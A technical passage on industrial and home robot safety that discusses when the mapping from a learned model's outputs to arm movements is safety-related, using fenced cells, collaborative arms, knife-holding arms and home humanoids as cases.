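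*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 covers hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Loading the wrong statistics file is easy to foresee, so an assessor shouldn't dismiss the worst movement as far-fetched.

In a fenced cell, the action mapping is normally not safety-related. If the fence is strong, the gate is interlocked and nobody is inside, the arm can swing in any direction without reaching a person. It may break itself or the workpiece, which is expensive but a safety problem only if the debris is dangerous.

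But the fence has to contain everything the arm could release. If a reversed gripper command drops a part from 1.5 m above the floor while the arm is moving horizontally at 2 m/s, the part lands about 1.1 m away. The assessment also has to cover maintenance. If the model runs while a technician is inside the fence, the fence no longer protects that person, and the cell has to meet the conditions for an arm working beside people.

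There is commercial pressure to remove fences. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said in the Claims Journal article that a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. Without the walls, a mapping error that used to cost money might injure someone.

For an arm working beside people, whether the action mapping is safety-related depends on the load and on what the risk assessment assumes. Suppose an arm with a padded gripper moves boxes of tissues, and the integrator has measured contact forces throughout the space it can reach, including for clamping, and found them acceptable. The arm could then move anywhere within its limits without causing serious harm, so the mapping is not safety-related.

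Force limits are not enough protection if the same arm holds a knife. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes any overlap between a dangerous tool and the human workspace as the most serious of three kinds of safety violation, though it doesn't count a failed task as a violation in itself. Jasmeet Singh, head of manufacturing at Infosys, similarly says in Manufacturing Dive that a robot with a sharp tool isn't truly collaborative without safeguards.

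The 200 mm clearance in the earlier AMLAS example is also a borderline case. If only the model and the mapping keep the gripper 200 mm from the person, the mapping is safety-related, because the 5.5 mm drift could use up that clearance in less than two seconds. If a safety-rated boundary stops the arm at 200 mm, the mapping affects only how often the arm reaches the boundary.

When the mapping is safety-related, adding a limit is usually better than bringing the mapping up to performance level d. The mapping is a few lines of arithmetic, so it is much easier to verify than the model. But verifying it doesn't guarantee a safe path, because the model can still choose a dangerous action. For the arm with the knife, the integrator could use speed and separation monitoring to stop the arm before anyone comes within reach, or put it behind a fence.

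The team should check the mapping even when it isn't safety-related. The evidence that dangerous movements are rare may come from trials of the model, and it applies only to the mapping used in those trials.

For a humanoid in a home, the action mapping is safety-related in almost any realistic assessment, because the conditions that make limits sufficient elsewhere are missing. There is no fence, and children and pets move unpredictably among clutter, as Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026). Stopping the robot may make it fall. It might also carry a towel, then a kettle, then a kitchen knife, and nobody does a new risk assessment for each.

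Makers of home robots also can't rely on ISO 10218, which covers only workplaces. Agility expects home robots to need more advanced technology and much stronger evidence than factory robots, and plans to work in industry before entering homes.

The maker can reduce its dependence on the mapping. It could build a light robot with weak arms, use a wheeled base that stays upright without power, or prevent the robot from picking up knives and hot pans, though this last measure would depend on recognising the objects correctly. For a heavy robot that balances on two legs, the maker would have to verify the balance controller's mapping as part of the stop function, and run the controller on safety-rated hardware with software it can show to be reliable. Ding and colleagues found that the computer running the G1's balance controller had no safety rating.
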